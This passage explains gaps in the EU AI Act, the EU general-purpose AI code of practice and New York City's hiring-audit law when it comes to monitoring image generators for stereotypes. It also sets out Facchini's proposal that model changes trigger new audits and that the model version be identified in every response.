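No provision of the EU's AI Act clearly requires a company to monitor an ordinary image generator for stereotypes. According to Facchini, Article 72 requires companies that offer high-risk AI systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and making illustrations isn't one of them. Even for a high-risk system built on another company's model, Facchini found no required notice period before that model changes.

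The EU AI Act also requires providers to mark generated images as artificial, but marking them doesn't reduce stereotypes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its monitoring commitments apply to the most capable models and focus on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they are unlikely to cover subtle stereotypes such as the way a generator poses women chefs.

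New York City has a more specific law on bias audits. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission an independent audit of AI tools they use in hiring, and each audit is valid for up to a year. The law doesn't cover the pictures in a recruitment brochure. Facchini's results also suggest that a year is too long when a provider can change its model at any time. Facchini proposes that a change to the model should trigger a new audit, and that providers should have to announce such changes and identify the model version in every response.
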